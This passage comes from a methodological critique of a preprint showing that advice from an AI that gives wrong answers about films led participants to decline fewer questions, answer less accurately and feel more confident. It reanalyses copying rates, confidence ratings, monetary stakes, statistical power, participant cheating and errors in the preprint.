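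Someone who copied the advice every time would have an expected score equal to the share of the 18 replies that would earn a point, because each reply had a one in three chance of appearing. The preprint doesn't include this calculation.

| What earns the copier a point | Replies | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the green turtle | 1 in 18 | 5.6% |
| Also the white uniform | 2 in 18 | 11.1% |
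| Also Monica's vehicle, shortened to "a car" | 5 in 18 | 27.8% |

In another borderline case, a participant might have answered "braids" after reading a reply that describes Agatha's hair as two braids wound into buns above her ears. The researchers accepted "a braid going around her head", so the coders would have had to decide whether to accept "braids" too.

In the AI groups without stakes, participants got 10.0% of the questions right in Study 2, 10.5% in Study 3 and 7.2% in Study 4. All three figures fall between 5.6% and 11.1%, the range you'd expect if nearly everyone copied nearly everything. They also suggest that most people typed the name of the car and that the coders marked "Fiat" as wrong, because copying alone would otherwise have given a score of at least 22%.

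Study 2 allows a closer check because the researchers counted how often people asked for advice (on 91% of questions without stakes). If people copied the advice every time they asked for it and did as well as the control group on the remaining questions, they would get between 7.6% and 12.7% right, depending on whether "white with dark blue trim" earns a point. They actually got 10.0% right, near the middle of that range.

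An average score can't show how often people copied the advice. A group that copied 80% of the time and otherwise matched the control group would also get about 10% right, if only the green turtle counted. A group that often rejected the advice and then guessed badly would get the same score. The preprint's text and tables give no direct rate of copying. According to the abstract, people who played for money followed the advice less, but the evidence is that they asked less often and got more answers right.

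The random choice of replies offers a much better way to measure copying. About a third of the people who asked about Asenath's pet got the reply "monkey", a third got "falcon" and a third got "dove". If the survey software recorded who saw which reply, one could take the rate at which people typed "falcon" after seeing that reply and subtract the rate among people who saw one of the other two. The difference would measure the effect of the reply's content, separate from anything participants might have thought of themselves. Similar studies should record which reply each participant saw.

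### Where the correct answers went

An answer can be declined, correct or wrong. The preprint reports how many were declined and how many were correct, and the rest were wrong. The last column of the table divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions people attempted, not by all six questions. All the figures are for participants with no money at stake.

| Study | Group | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Correct, of those attempted |
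|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Control | 17.3% | 27.6% | 55.1% | 33% |
| 2 | AI | 1.4% | 10.0% | 88.6% | 10% |
| 3 | Control | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% | 41% |
| 3 | AI | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% | 11% |
| 4 | Control | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% | 41% |
| 4 | AI | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% | 7% |

In Study 3, the control group declined 31.7% of the questions. Because people were assigned to groups at random, those with AI access would have declined about as many without it. They declined only 1.7%, so they answered an additional 30% of the questions. If all of these additional answers had been wrong and nothing else had changed, wrong answers would have risen from 40.5% to 70.5%. They rose to 87.8%, and the other 17.3 points can only have come from questions that people would otherwise have got right.

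Besides prompting answers to questions people would have declined, the advice displaced at least 62% of the correct answers the group would have given without it, or about one question per person. Allowing for sampling error, the loss is between 14 and 21 points. This is a minimum, because copying the green turtle must have turned a few declined questions into correct answers, and each of those offsets one more correct answer lost elsewhere.

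Accuracy per attempted answer fell from 41% to 11% with AI access, partly because people gave wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have declined, and partly because wrong answers replaced correct ones. The first change alone would have lowered accuracy to 28%. The second accounts for the rest of the fall.

*It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026), a study of how people decide to give up on a question, shows that declining normally raises the accuracy of the answers people do submit. In one experiment, people answered general knowledge questions for small rewards and penalties. Those who had to submit every answer got 46% right. Those who could click "I don't know" withheld 41% of their answers and got 65% of the rest right. Declining helped the control group in the film study in the same way. They got 28% of all questions right, but 41% of those they attempted. In the AI group the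 two figures were nearly the same, 10.5% and 10.7%, because people declined very few questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the displaced answers that people "abandoned answers they knew, or could have reached". The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, because some of the control group's correct answers may have been lucky guesses rather than answers people knew or could have worked out.

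In a simple hypothetical case, this explains most of the loss. Suppose half the control group guessed "a car" for Monica and half guessed "green" for the turtle, without having seen either film. Each question is a sixth of the score, so these guesses would supply 16.7 of the control group's 27.8 points. People who copied the advice and named the make of car would lose all 8.3 points on Monica's vehicle. They would lose another 2.8 on the turtle, because the advised answer is green only a third of the time. Together, these losses account for 11 of the 17.3 points, without anyone abandoning an answer they knew. The figure of one half is invented, but it isn't far-fetched for people who were willing to guess.

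Results for each question would show how much of this happened. Agatha's crown braid is probably the hardest of the six answers to guess, so a large drop in correct answers to that question would be the best evidence that people gave up answers they remembered. Recording each person's answer before showing the advice, as Kokje and colleagues did with faces, would be even more direct.

### How sure people were

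The rating question in Study 2 was "How confident are you about your answer?". Without stakes, the average rating out of 100 was 29.6 in the control group and 75.9 in the AI group. (With stakes, the gap was smaller but still large.)

The control group looks well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy. Its average confidence was about 30, and it got 28% of the questions right. The AI group's average confidence was 76, and it got 10% right. The comparison is loose because the researchers didn't ask people to estimate their chance of being right, and a 30 may just mean "not very confident". Still, 76 is too high for 10% accuracy on any reading of the scale.

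The confidence rating may have been a sensible rating of the source, though. Someone who copied "falcon" and was then asked how confident they were could base their rating on little except their general experience of chatbots. A person who thinks these tools are right about films three times out of four might well have put 75. The ratings can't show whether people trusted the AI or felt they knew the answer themselves.

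Some of the rise in confidence might also come from people declining less often. The control group declined 17.3% of the questions, and people who had just typed "I don't know" may have rated their confidence at zero. Those ratings would lower the control group's average and barely change the AI group's, even if both groups were equally sure of the answers they did give.

The preprint doesn't report confidence separately for declined and attempted questions, but the group averages put an upper limit on this effect. If everyone who declined gave a rating of zero, the control group's average for attempted answers would be 29.6 divided by 0.827, or about 36, and the AI group's would rise from 76 to 77. The gap would shrink from 46 points to 41, so fewer declined answers could explain at most about a tenth of it.

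Assuming a rating of zero also makes this explanation look as strong as possible. In Ackerman's general knowledge experiment, people had to give an answer and rate it before they could withhold it. The answers they withheld had an average rating of 30, compared with 72 for those they submitted. If people in the film study also rated their declined questions at about 30, the average needs no correction. A few might have entered 100 to say they were certain that they didn't know, in which case the control group's confidence in its real answers was even lower than the average.

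Thirteen participants are missing from the confidence analysis, and the sample sizes behind the preprint's tests imply that all of them were in the groups without AI. They may have skipped the rating because they had declined every question and saw no answer to rate. Only four of them were in the group without stakes, too few to change the result much.

Confidence and the decision to answer are normally closely related. *Conversational pragmatics* (2023), a study of how people report memories in different social settings, found a correlation of 0.80 to 0.82 between them. The confidence ratings in Study 2 are therefore relevant to how the AI stopped people from declining. The advice could have made people more confident, or it could have lowered the confidence they required before answering. Marcoccia and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

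Their own data seem to fit the other explanation better, because average confidence in attempted answers roughly doubled. If people had only lowered the confidence they required before answering, they would have started giving answers they were unsure of, and that average would have fallen. A rise that large would by itself take most people past their threshold. Ackerman also found that people withheld answers at about the same level of confidence whether the payment rule emphasised speed, losses or neither, though she didn't test advice.

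This isn't conclusive, because participants rated their confidence after they had answered. Typing "falcon" may have made some of them surer that it was a falcon. Asking participants for a rating when the advice appears, before they type anything, would help separate the two explanations.

### Whether the rating question discouraged declining

The rating question is the obvious explanation for why the Study 2 control group declined so few questions. Without stakes, this group declined 17%, compared with 32% in Study 3. The gap is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

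The question is worded as if there were an answer. Someone who left the field blank and then has to rate it may feel they have done the task wrongly, and guess on the remaining films.

Psychologists call it reactivity when measuring something changes it, and they have studied whether confidence ratings have this effect. Their results support this explanation less than one might expect. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (2024) cites eight studies for the idea that such ratings change people's decisions and two against it. But the direction of the change varies, and the most relevant experiments don't suggest that the ratings make people guess more.

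Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making*, had 28 people judge whether a rectangle contained more orange or more blue. They rated their confidence after half of the pictures and pressed a number the computer had picked after the other half. When they had to rate their confidence, they took longer to decide (about 1.7 seconds instead of 1.5) and were right slightly more often (82% instead of 79%). In a second experiment, 28 other people compared numbers of dots, and they were also slower and more accurate when they rated their confidence. A statistical model of the response times indicated that people were waiting for more evidence before deciding. Li and colleagues think that repeated questions about confidence remind people that they could be wrong.

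If the film question had worked like that, people would have declined more. But participants in these experiments could not decline, so if they had doubts, they could only take longer to answer.

Ackerman let people decline to answer in a pilot study with 126 participants and multiple-choice word puzzles. One group could click "I don't know" straight away, while the other had to choose an answer and rate it before opting out. People opted out of about 13% of the puzzles, with no significant difference between the groups. If anything, the group that could skip the rating opted out slightly less. This is the closest published comparison to the film study, but it isn't very close. Both groups apparently rated the answers they submitted, so the pilot tested the effect of having to answer and rate before opting out, not the effect of rating itself. Choosing one of four options also takes less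 effort than thinking up an answer, such as a hairstyle.

Confidence ratings may affect some people more than others. The review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that self-assured people did better on a reasoning test when they rated their confidence, while people with little faith in their ability did worse. It also describes a study of general knowledge questions, a task closer to the film quiz, in which ratings had no effect.

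The wording could be part of the cause. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, gave 102 people a set of visual puzzles. After each puzzle, one group rated how confident they were in their answer, another how confident they were that two coloured squares matched, and a third to what extent the squares matched. The groups' average scores were about the same. But people who had predicted a high score for themselves did better, relative to those who had predicted a low one, in the two groups that kept reading the word "confident" than in the third. In a second experiment, this pattern was not clear when the question asked how "likely" the answer was to be correct, although the results for "likely" and "confident" did not differ significantly.

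Study 2 repeated the word "confident" after each of its six questions. This may have encouraged self-assured people to answer when they would otherwise have declined, but this is a guess, because the puzzle experiments measured scores and not willingness to answer.

The rating question remains the leading explanation because of the pattern across the five film studies, though the outside evidence is mixed and comes from different tasks. A future study could easily test this by randomly assigning half of each group to rate their confidence. Asking for all the ratings after the last film would avoid most of the problem, but people would remember less accurately how sure they had felt.

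The Study 2 control group declined to answer less often than the Study 3 control group, by 14 percentage points, but its share of wrong answers was 15 points higher and its share of correct answers was practically the same. The extra answers were mostly bad guesses, which suggests that people in the other studies who said "I don't know" were usually right that they didn't know.

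## Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones

Wrong answers cost participants nothing in Studies 1a and 1b, so they might have rarely declined to answer only because they had no reason to be careful. In Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues therefore put ten cents at stake on each question for about half of the participants, some 400 people per study, to see whether they would go back to saying "I don't know" when mistakes could lose them money.

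### When answering pays

If a participant has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns her an average of $0.10 × *p* − $0.10 × (1 − *p*), or $0.10 × (2*p* − 1). This is zero when *p* is 50%, so she should answer above that point and decline below it. Answering loses her an average of four cents when *p* is 30% and earns her about five when it is 76%.

In Study 2, the average confidence of people with AI access and no stakes was 76 out of 100. If that number is roughly their idea of their chance of being right, the payment rule tells them to answer. The stakes can expose people who copy advice they don't believe, but they give people who do believe it no reason to decline. (Whether believing it was reasonable is a separate question.)

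Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger stakes would restore more of the missing "I don't know" answers. Larger sums might make people think harder, but if a right answer earned $10 and a wrong one lost $10, the break-even point would still be 50% confidence. Someone who remained 76% sure would do best to answer, unless she disliked risk.

To move the break-even point, the penalty has to change relative to the reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for this, in a proposal for scoring AI systems. If answering should pay only above a confidence level *t*, the penalty must be *t*/(1 − *t*) times the reward. For 76%, that is about 3.2 times, so a wrong film answer would have to cost around 32 cents. (One of the paper's own examples has a slip. It lists a penalty of 2 for 75% confidence, where the formula gives 3.)

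### How people decide what to withhold

Good experimental evidence supports the expectation that people decline to answer more often when errors cost more. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) proposed that people set how confident they must be before answering according to what they stand to gain or lose.

They tested this on 71 students at the University of Haifa with 60 general knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate the chance that they were right. They then retook the test and could skip questions. One group gained a shekel for a correct answer and lost a shekel for a wrong one, the same ratio as in the film studies. The other group lost ten shekels for each mistake.

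Students facing the high penalty answered an average of 26.9 of the 60 questions, compared with 30.9 in the other group. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated thresholds from these choices of 84% for the high-penalty group and 61% for the other. The break-even points were 91% and 50%, so the students adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the payoffs warranted.

The film participants were much less selective. Someone who answers only when she really has a better than even chance of being right will, over many questions, get more than half of her answers right. The control groups with stakes, which had no AI, got only 42% to 45% of their attempted answers right, so they answered more often than was in their interest. Koriat and Goldsmith's students got at least 76% right under the same ratio of payment to penalty, though they had just rated every answer, which may have helped them choose.

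A second experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith more closely resembles reading bad advice. They gave 30 students some deceptive questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. Average confidence on these questions was 32%, but only 12% of the answers were right. The students still relied on their confidence to decide which answers to give. Their confidence averaged 67% for the answers they gave and 15% for those they withheld.

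Marcoccia and colleagues cite this work to support the expectation that people will decline to answer more often when advice conflicts with their own view. That follows only if the conflict makes them less sure. In Study 2, people with AI access were far more confident than people without it, so on Koriat and Goldsmith's account they should decline less often, however wrong the advice is.

### What the stakes changed

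The table shows the groups that played for money, with changes in percentage points relative to the matching group without stakes. The last column is calculated from the preprint's figures and assumes that participants actually lost money for wrong answers.

| Study | Group | Declined | Change | Correct | Change | Average result per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Control | 21.1% | +3.8 | 33.4% | +5.8 | −$0.07 |
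| 2 | AI | 1.8% | +0.4 | 17.3% | +7.3 | −$0.38 |
| 3 | Control | 40.7% | +8.9 | 26.9% | −0.9 | −$0.03 |
| 3 | AI | 7.8% | +6.2 | 16.0% | +5.5 | −$0.36 |
| 4 | Control | 39.3% | +4.8 | 27.1% | 0.0 | −$0.04 |
| 4 | AI | 7.1% | +6.0 | 14.3% | +7.2 | −$0.39 |

In Study 2, where participants read the rule only once, neither change in how often they declined was statistically significant. In Study 3, where they saw a reminder at every question, both changes were significant. In Study 4, only the change in the AI group was significant.

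Money also made people ask for advice less often. The average number of questions on which they asked for it, out of six, fell from 5.44 to 4.93 in Study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. They still asked on roughly four questions in five.

Participants noticed the money and acted on it, but people with AI access still declined to answer far less often than people without it. The difference was 19 percentage points in Study 2, 33 in Study 3 and 32 in Study 4, about as large as when no money was at stake. Carelessness therefore can't be the main reason people with access declined less often, unless ten cents was too little to make them care.

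Only Study 2 measured confidence. Playing for money raised the control group's average confidence from 29.6 to 37.7, while the AI group's average went from 75.9 to 73.5, a change small enough to be chance. The control group also got more answers right when it played for money, so its extra confidence may have been justified. People may have thought harder or looked the answers up, but the researchers didn't record whether anyone used other sources.

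The AI group's confidence cost it money. People who were right 73.5% of the time would win about 28 cents over six questions, but the group lost an average of 38 cents.

### The prediction that failed

Marcoccia and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that stakes would increase declining less when people had AI access. In Study 3, stakes raised declining by 8.9 points without the AI and by 6.2 points with it. The interaction is the difference between those two changes, −2.8 points before rounding. It has the predicted sign, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = .506). In Study 2, the interaction was −3.4 points (p = .312), and in Study 4 it was +1.2 points (p = .784). (One summary sentence in the preprint gives .274 for Study 2, which is the p-value of a different test, on confidence.)

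The prediction made sense given the break-even point. Once money was involved, control participants who were 30% sure had a reason to decline, while people who were 76% sure because of the AI did not. But the prediction depended on stakes having a solid effect in the control group. The researchers' secondary prediction was that stakes would have this effect, and it held up only in Study 3, so there was little effect for the AI to reduce.

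Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access and stakes acted "largely independently", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The preprint doesn't report an average of the three interactions, but weighting them by precision gives −2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6.4 to +2.4. Stakes increased how often people in the control groups declined by only five or six points on average, so the AI could have removed a good part of that increase without the studies detecting it.

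The result also depends on how one measures change. In percentage points, stakes had similar effects in both groups of Study 3. In relative terms, declining more than quadrupled in the AI group, from 1.7% to 7.8%, and rose by less than a third in the control group, so one could say that people with AI access responded more strongly to money. The preregistered analysis used percentage points, so that is the test that counts here, but anyone planning a similar study should decide beforehand whether their theory is about absolute or relative change.

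### Why money helped only the AI group get more right

In Studies 3 and 4, the effect of stakes on correctness depended on access to the AI. In Study 3, stakes raised the share of correct answers by 5.5 percentage points with the AI and made practically no difference without it (p = .026 for the interaction). In Study 4, the gain was 7.2 points in the AI group, and the control group had none (p = .011). One sentence in the preprint's account of Study 4 mistakenly states that accuracy rose when the AI was "unavailable". In Study 2, both groups improved by similar amounts, and there was no clear interaction. The researchers label the correctness analyses as exploratory, so this finding needs more caution than a confirmed prediction would.

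The simplest explanation is that money can make people use what they know but can't give them new knowledge. In the control group of Study 3, stakes reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points, and people declined to answer instead. In the AI group, stakes reduced wrong answers by almost 12 points, with about half replaced by "I don't know" and half by correct answers. Some people with AI access apparently had a better answer of their own and used it once a mistake would cost them money. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, but not their ability to do so.

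Asking less often probably accounts for some of the improvement. If people had copied the advice whenever they asked for it, and otherwise done as well as the control group, the drop in requests would have raised correctness by only two or three points in Studies 2 and 3, but it rose by 7.3 and 5.5. The drop could explain more of the gain if the people who stopped asking were those who knew the answer. But it can't explain Study 4, where the advice was always on screen and correctness rose just as much. In that study, at least, people must have overridden the advice.

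Participants may have looked up the answers instead of remembering them. But if playing for money had led many people to use a search engine, the control groups in Studies 3 and 4 should have improved too, and they didn't.

Vaguer answers are a more serious alternative explanation. Koriat and Goldsmith point out that people can protect their accuracy by giving a more general answer, as well as by withholding one. A participant who doubts that Monica drives a Fiat 500 can type "a car", which the researchers accepted as correct. If a third of the AI group had switched from naming the make to typing "a car" because of the stakes, correctness would have risen by 5.6 points, the whole gain in Study 3, without anyone recalling anything about the film. The one-third is hypothetical, but the researchers could check their data to see whether the gain came mainly from that question. An improvement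 on the question about Agatha's braids would be much better evidence that people had gone back to their own memories.

In Studies 3 and 4, stakes closed only a little over a third of the gap in correctness between people with and without AI access.

### What access to the AI cost

In Study 3 with stakes, people gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining a question. The AI group declined 7.8% of the six questions, got 16.0% right and got 76.2% wrong. That is 3.6 more wrong answers than correct ones per person, for an average loss of $0.36. The control group got 26.9% right and 32.4% wrong, for an average loss of about $0.03.

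Access to the AI therefore cost the average participant about 33 cents in Study 3. The same calculation gives 31 cents in Study 2 and 35 cents in Study 4. For comparison, the base pay was £0.30, or roughly 40 cents. A participant who typed "I don't know" six times would have broken even, which is better than the average result of every group in the table.

Most of the 33 cents, about 20, came from wrong answers where people would otherwise have said "I don't know", at ten cents each. The other 13 came from wrong answers that replaced correct ones. These were less common but cost twenty cents each, because the person lost the reward and also paid the penalty.

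### Whether anyone paid for their mistakes

Six wrong answers would cost a participant $0.60, which is more than the base pay. The preprint contains no explanation of what happened to participants who ended with a negative total. The answer may be in the online instructions, and what participants read there matters as much as what they eventually received.

Deducting losses from the base pay would have been difficult. According to Prolific's help page *Can I adjust how much my study pays?*, researchers can add bonuses but can't reduce payments once a study is published. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro could have given everyone a bonus in advance and subtracted losses from it, but the preprint mentions no such bonus. They may instead have treated a negative total as zero.

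If so, and if participants knew it, they had more reason to guess. Declining every question earns no bonus, but answering a single question with a 30% chance of being right earns three cents on average, because a mistake costs nothing. Someone who expects to finish below zero anyway also has no reason to hold back a guess.

This would matter most in the control group. Someone who trusts the AI expects to finish with a profit, so she believes that each mistake will cost her ten cents. Someone who has no AI and is 30% sure of her answers expects a loss, and if losses aren't collected, she has no reason to decline. The stakes would then have little effect on declining in the control group, leaving little effect for AI access to weaken as predicted. This might partly explain why the prediction failed. It would also mean that nobody actually paid the 33 cents used to measure harm.

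Koriat and Goldsmith also assured their students that they wouldn't have to pay any losses, and the higher penalty still made the students more selective. But most of the answers those students chose to give were right. Under the even payment rule, a mistake therefore usually reduced their winnings, whereas few people in the film studies had any winnings to lose.

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), a registered experiment by Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky at Clemson University, deals with this by giving participants money to lose. They count objects in pictures in sets of 30 tasks and start each set with $4.50. A correct answer earns $0.25, and a wrong one costs $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375, depending on the group. Participants therefore break even at 33%, 50% or 60% accuracy, which lets the researchers test whether people respond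 to the penalty itself. The registration contained no results when it was last updated in September 2026.

A film quiz could do the same for very little money. A starting bonus of $0.60 would cover even six mistakes, and it is equivalent to paying $0.20 for a correct answer, $0.10 for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. The break-even point stays at 50%, and no participant would owe money at the end. However, people may mind missing a gain less than losing money they already have.

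## Sample, statistics and the figures that reached the press

### Who took part

Marcoccia and colleagues aimed to recruit 300 people for each of the first two experiments and 800 for each of the other three, all through Prolific. Complete responses slightly exceeded these targets because some people finished the survey without registering it on Prolific. From Study 1b on, participants had to be based in the United States and could not have taken part in an earlier experiment.

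A few people completed the same experiment twice, and the researchers kept only the response each person started first. This is the right choice because on a second attempt a person has already seen the questions and may have been assigned to the other group. The researchers dropped 72 of 3,204 complete responses, or about 2%. The preprint reports no other exclusions, such as for failed attention checks, so the researchers had little room to improve the results by choosing whom to leave out.

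Prolific's participants aren't a random sample of Americans. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada and found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. People who use chatbots less might have asked for advice on fewer than nine questions out of ten.

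### How many people the tests needed

For Study 1a, the researchers calculated that 254 people would give the experiment 99% power, meaning a 99% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation if one existed. Psychologists call a difference of that size a medium effect. Assuming groups of equal size, the actual difference was about 0.9 standard deviations in Study 1a and 1.3 in Study 1b, so both samples were more than large enough to detect it.

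For Studies 2 to 4, the researchers calculated that they needed 648 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a "small" interaction between AI access and stakes. The interaction is small by statistical convention (f² = 0.02, where f² compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left unexplained), but it equals 14 percentage points in Study 2 and 17 or 18 points in Studies 3 and 4.

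That is far larger than the prediction allowed. In the control groups, stakes increased the rate of declining by only 4 to 9 points, and the AI could at most have cancelled that increase. Even if the AI had cancelled it completely, the chance of a significant result would have been about one in five in Studies 2 and 4, and a little over half in Study 3. Reliably detecting the complete loss of a six-point increase would take roughly 3,000 people in one experiment, nearly as many as took part in all five. The failed prediction is therefore weak evidence that the idea behind it was wrong.

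### The tests

In Studies 1a and 1b, the researchers compared the two groups with Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that scores vary equally in both groups. This suits the data, because almost no one with AI access declined anything, while the control group varied widely. The test was one-tailed, so it could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. One-tailed tests make a significant result easier to get, but these results would also have been significant in a two-tailed test. That would have required a test statistic of about 2, and the statistic was 8.3 in Study 1a and 11.8 in Study 1b.

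A one-tailed test gives a confidence interval with no upper limit. With 95% confidence, access reduced the rate of declining by at least 23.5 percentage points in Study 1a and at least 34.2 in Study 1b.

Studies 2 to 4 used linear regression, which for two yes-or-no factors means adding and subtracting group averages. The interaction, such as the −2.8 points in Study 3, is the combined effect of AI access and stakes minus the sum of their separate effects. The regression tests whether it is further from zero than chance would produce.

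Ordinary regression assumes equal variation across groups, which these data violate. This makes almost no difference for the interaction, whose standard error in Study 3 is about 4.2 points whether it comes from the regression or is recalculated from each group's own variation. It matters slightly more for the secondary prediction, that stakes would make the control group decline more often. In Study 3, the preregistered regression gives p = .003 for this prediction, but the main text gives a more conservative p = .022, from a comparison within the control groups alone. By either method, the result is significant in Study 3 but not in Studies 2 and 4.

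### What the researchers predicted and what they explored

| Finding | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI access reduces declining | Preregistered prediction in Study 1a | Supported, and repeated in every later study |
| Stakes increase declining without the AI | Preregistered secondary prediction in Studies 2 to 4 | Supported only in Study 3 |
| AI access weakens the effect of stakes on declining | Preregistered main prediction in Studies 2 to 4 | Not supported |
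| AI access reduces correctness | Exploratory | Large drop in Studies 2 to 4 |
| AI access raises confidence | Exploratory | Large rise in Study 2, the only study that measured it |
| Stakes improve correctness more with the AI | Exploratory | Significant in Studies 3 and 4, not in Study 2 |

Two of the three findings that reached the headlines, on correctness and confidence, are therefore exploratory. Marcoccia and colleagues had few outcomes to choose from, which reduces the usual risk that researchers look at many outcomes and report the most striking one. The drop in correctness also appeared in three separate samples, each time far larger than chance would produce. The rise in confidence is just as clear statistically, but nobody has repeated it with these questions.

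More caution is warranted for the last row. The precision-weighted average of the three interactions is 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 8.0, so the pattern is probably real. But researchers should predict it in advance and test it again before anyone relies on it.

### Participants who look the answers up

Nobody supervises online participants, so someone in the control group can ask ChatGPT about Asenath's pet and type "a cat". If many people did this, the control group would no longer show how people answer without AI.

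Published estimates of how often online participants use AI range from 0% to 35%, according to Sehgal and colleagues, and most come from a single study or type of task. Sehgal and colleagues looked at many studies at once by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly to 712,930 submissions on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions. About 68% of the people had used it this way at least once, but 21 of them accounted for almost two thirds of the cases. The 1% figure excludes web searches and other chatbots, and three quarters of these people also used another AI service.

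Two studies from the summer of 2025 looked for signs such as pasted text and found more. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) flagged 8% of the Prolific participants in a five-minute survey, but that was only four of 50 people. They flagged 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a rival platform. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a rate of about 9% among 928 participants across three Prolific studies, despite deterrents.

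A more demanding task may tempt more people to seek help. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave adults in Argentina a business problem to solve in writing and told them not to use outside help. In the control group, 31% left the page during the task, and the researchers estimated that 13% had used AI.

The film quiz was short and paid little, and Sehgal and colleagues found less ChatGPT use in short, low-paid studies. But its questions are easy to look up, and a check for pasted text would miss someone who reads an answer such as "a cat" on a phone and types it. Quizzes on political knowledge may be the closest comparison. In *Who's cheating on your survey?*, Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues used web tracking and found that up to 12% of people looked up the answer to a given question, depending on its type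 and difficulty.

Cruces and colleagues point out that AI use in their control group makes their estimates conservative, because it makes the two groups more alike. In the film study, people in the control group who look up the answers also shrink the difference in declining to answer, because they no longer decline. But they widen the difference in correctness, because they would mostly be right, while the study's own AI was mostly wrong.

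Suppose 9% of the control group in Study 3 looked up every answer and got five of the six right, as ChatGPT did in the researchers' check. The other 91% must then have declined about 35% of the questions and got 22% right, compared with 32% and 28% for the whole group. If nobody in the AI group looked anything up, the effect of AI access on declining would be 33 points instead of 30, and the drop in correct answers would be 12 points instead of 17. If only 1% of the control group looked up the answers, both effects would change by less than a point.

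Graham (2025), in *How to Deal with Cheating in Online Surveys*, advises researchers to work out which results are at risk if participants look up answers, and then choose a remedy. In this study, looking up answers mainly threatens the estimate of how many fewer questions people answered correctly because of the AI.

Looking up answers should also leave traces in the data. If many people in the control group had done it, the group would contain a cluster of people with five or six correct answers. Some would give details that few people remember, such as the cat's name, Akia. Others would repeat a chatbot's mistakes, such as saying that Monica's car was a Toyota Auris, which few people would think of unless they had asked Claude or found the same web page.

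A future study could record when participants leave the page, as Cruces and colleagues did, and ask them not to use AI. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who had read such a request, compared with four of the 50 who hadn't. These groups are too small to show that asking works, but a request is easy to add.

### Six questions are a small sample

All 3,132 participants answered the same six questions. Adding participants makes the averages for those questions more precise, but it doesn't show how people would respond to other questions. Repeating the experiment five times doesn't show this either. From Study 1b onward, the advice also came from the same 18 texts.

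Suppose the access effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points. An average over six questions would then estimate the effect for similar questions with a standard error of about 6 points (15 divided by the square root of 6), however many people took part. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 16 points either way. The interval for the 30-point drop in declining in Study 3 would still be well clear of zero, but the interval for the 17-point drop in correctness would only just exclude it.

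The 15 points are invented. Anyone could calculate the real variation from the data posted online. It may well be larger for correctness than for declining, because the accepted answers and the recorded advice differ so much between questions.

Some methodologists worry less about whether the questions are representative. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose their materials for internal validity, so that the difference they measure comes from the factor they are studying. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, which he wrote with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, adds that averaging over all items makes it unlikely that anyone will notice a flaw in one of them, and proposes a chart that shows each item's results separately.

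By this standard, the result on declining is well supported, because both groups saw the same questions and differed only in access to the AI. The result on correctness is less secure, because most of the drop could have come from the question about Monica's vehicle, where "a car" earned a point and "Fiat 500" didn't. A chart with six pairs of averages would show whether it did.

In a better design, each participant would answer six questions drawn at random from a pool of 60. With 200 people per group, about 20 people in each group would answer each question, and the standard error in the hypothetical case above would fall from 6 points to 2. The study would take participants no longer. The hard part would be finding 60 questions that the model reliably gets wrong.

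### Slips in the preprint

The preprint contains several small inconsistencies.

| Where | What it prints | What the other figures support |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of Studies 2 to 4 | p = .274 for the Study 2 interaction on declining | p = .312 |
| Text on Study 4 | Incentives raise accuracy when the AI is "unavailable" | When it is available |
| Table on declining, Study 2 | 831 participants | 812 |
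| Same table, effect of stakes without the AI | t = 1.43 | t = 1.145 |
| Table on confidence, Study 2 | p = .264 for stakes with the AI | p = .274 |
| Table on correctness, Study 3 | 863 participants; interaction p = .018 | 842 participants; p = .026 |
| Table on correctness, Study 4 | 876 participants | 853 |
| Note on Studies 1a and 1b | Implies that both were preregistered | Only Study 1a was |

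None of these errors changes a conclusion. The sample sizes given for Studies 2 and 4 are wrong, but the degrees of freedom, which depend on sample size, show that the tests used the final samples. In Study 3, the degrees of freedom for the interaction match a sample of 863 people. That result probably comes from an earlier analysis that still included the duplicates, although the researchers report 862 complete responses. Without the duplicates, the interaction shrinks from 6.6 to 6.3 points and stays significant.

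The word "unavailable" is the mistake most likely to mislead, because it reverses the finding. The .274 is easier to explain because it belongs to the test on confidence and is also the t-value of the interaction in Study 4, so someone could easily have copied it from the wrong place.

### Where the headline figures come from

The Next Web reported that with AI advice, willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All three pairs match the preprint, but they describe different people.

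| Reported change | Origin |
|---|---|
| "I don't know": 44% to 3% | Study 1b |
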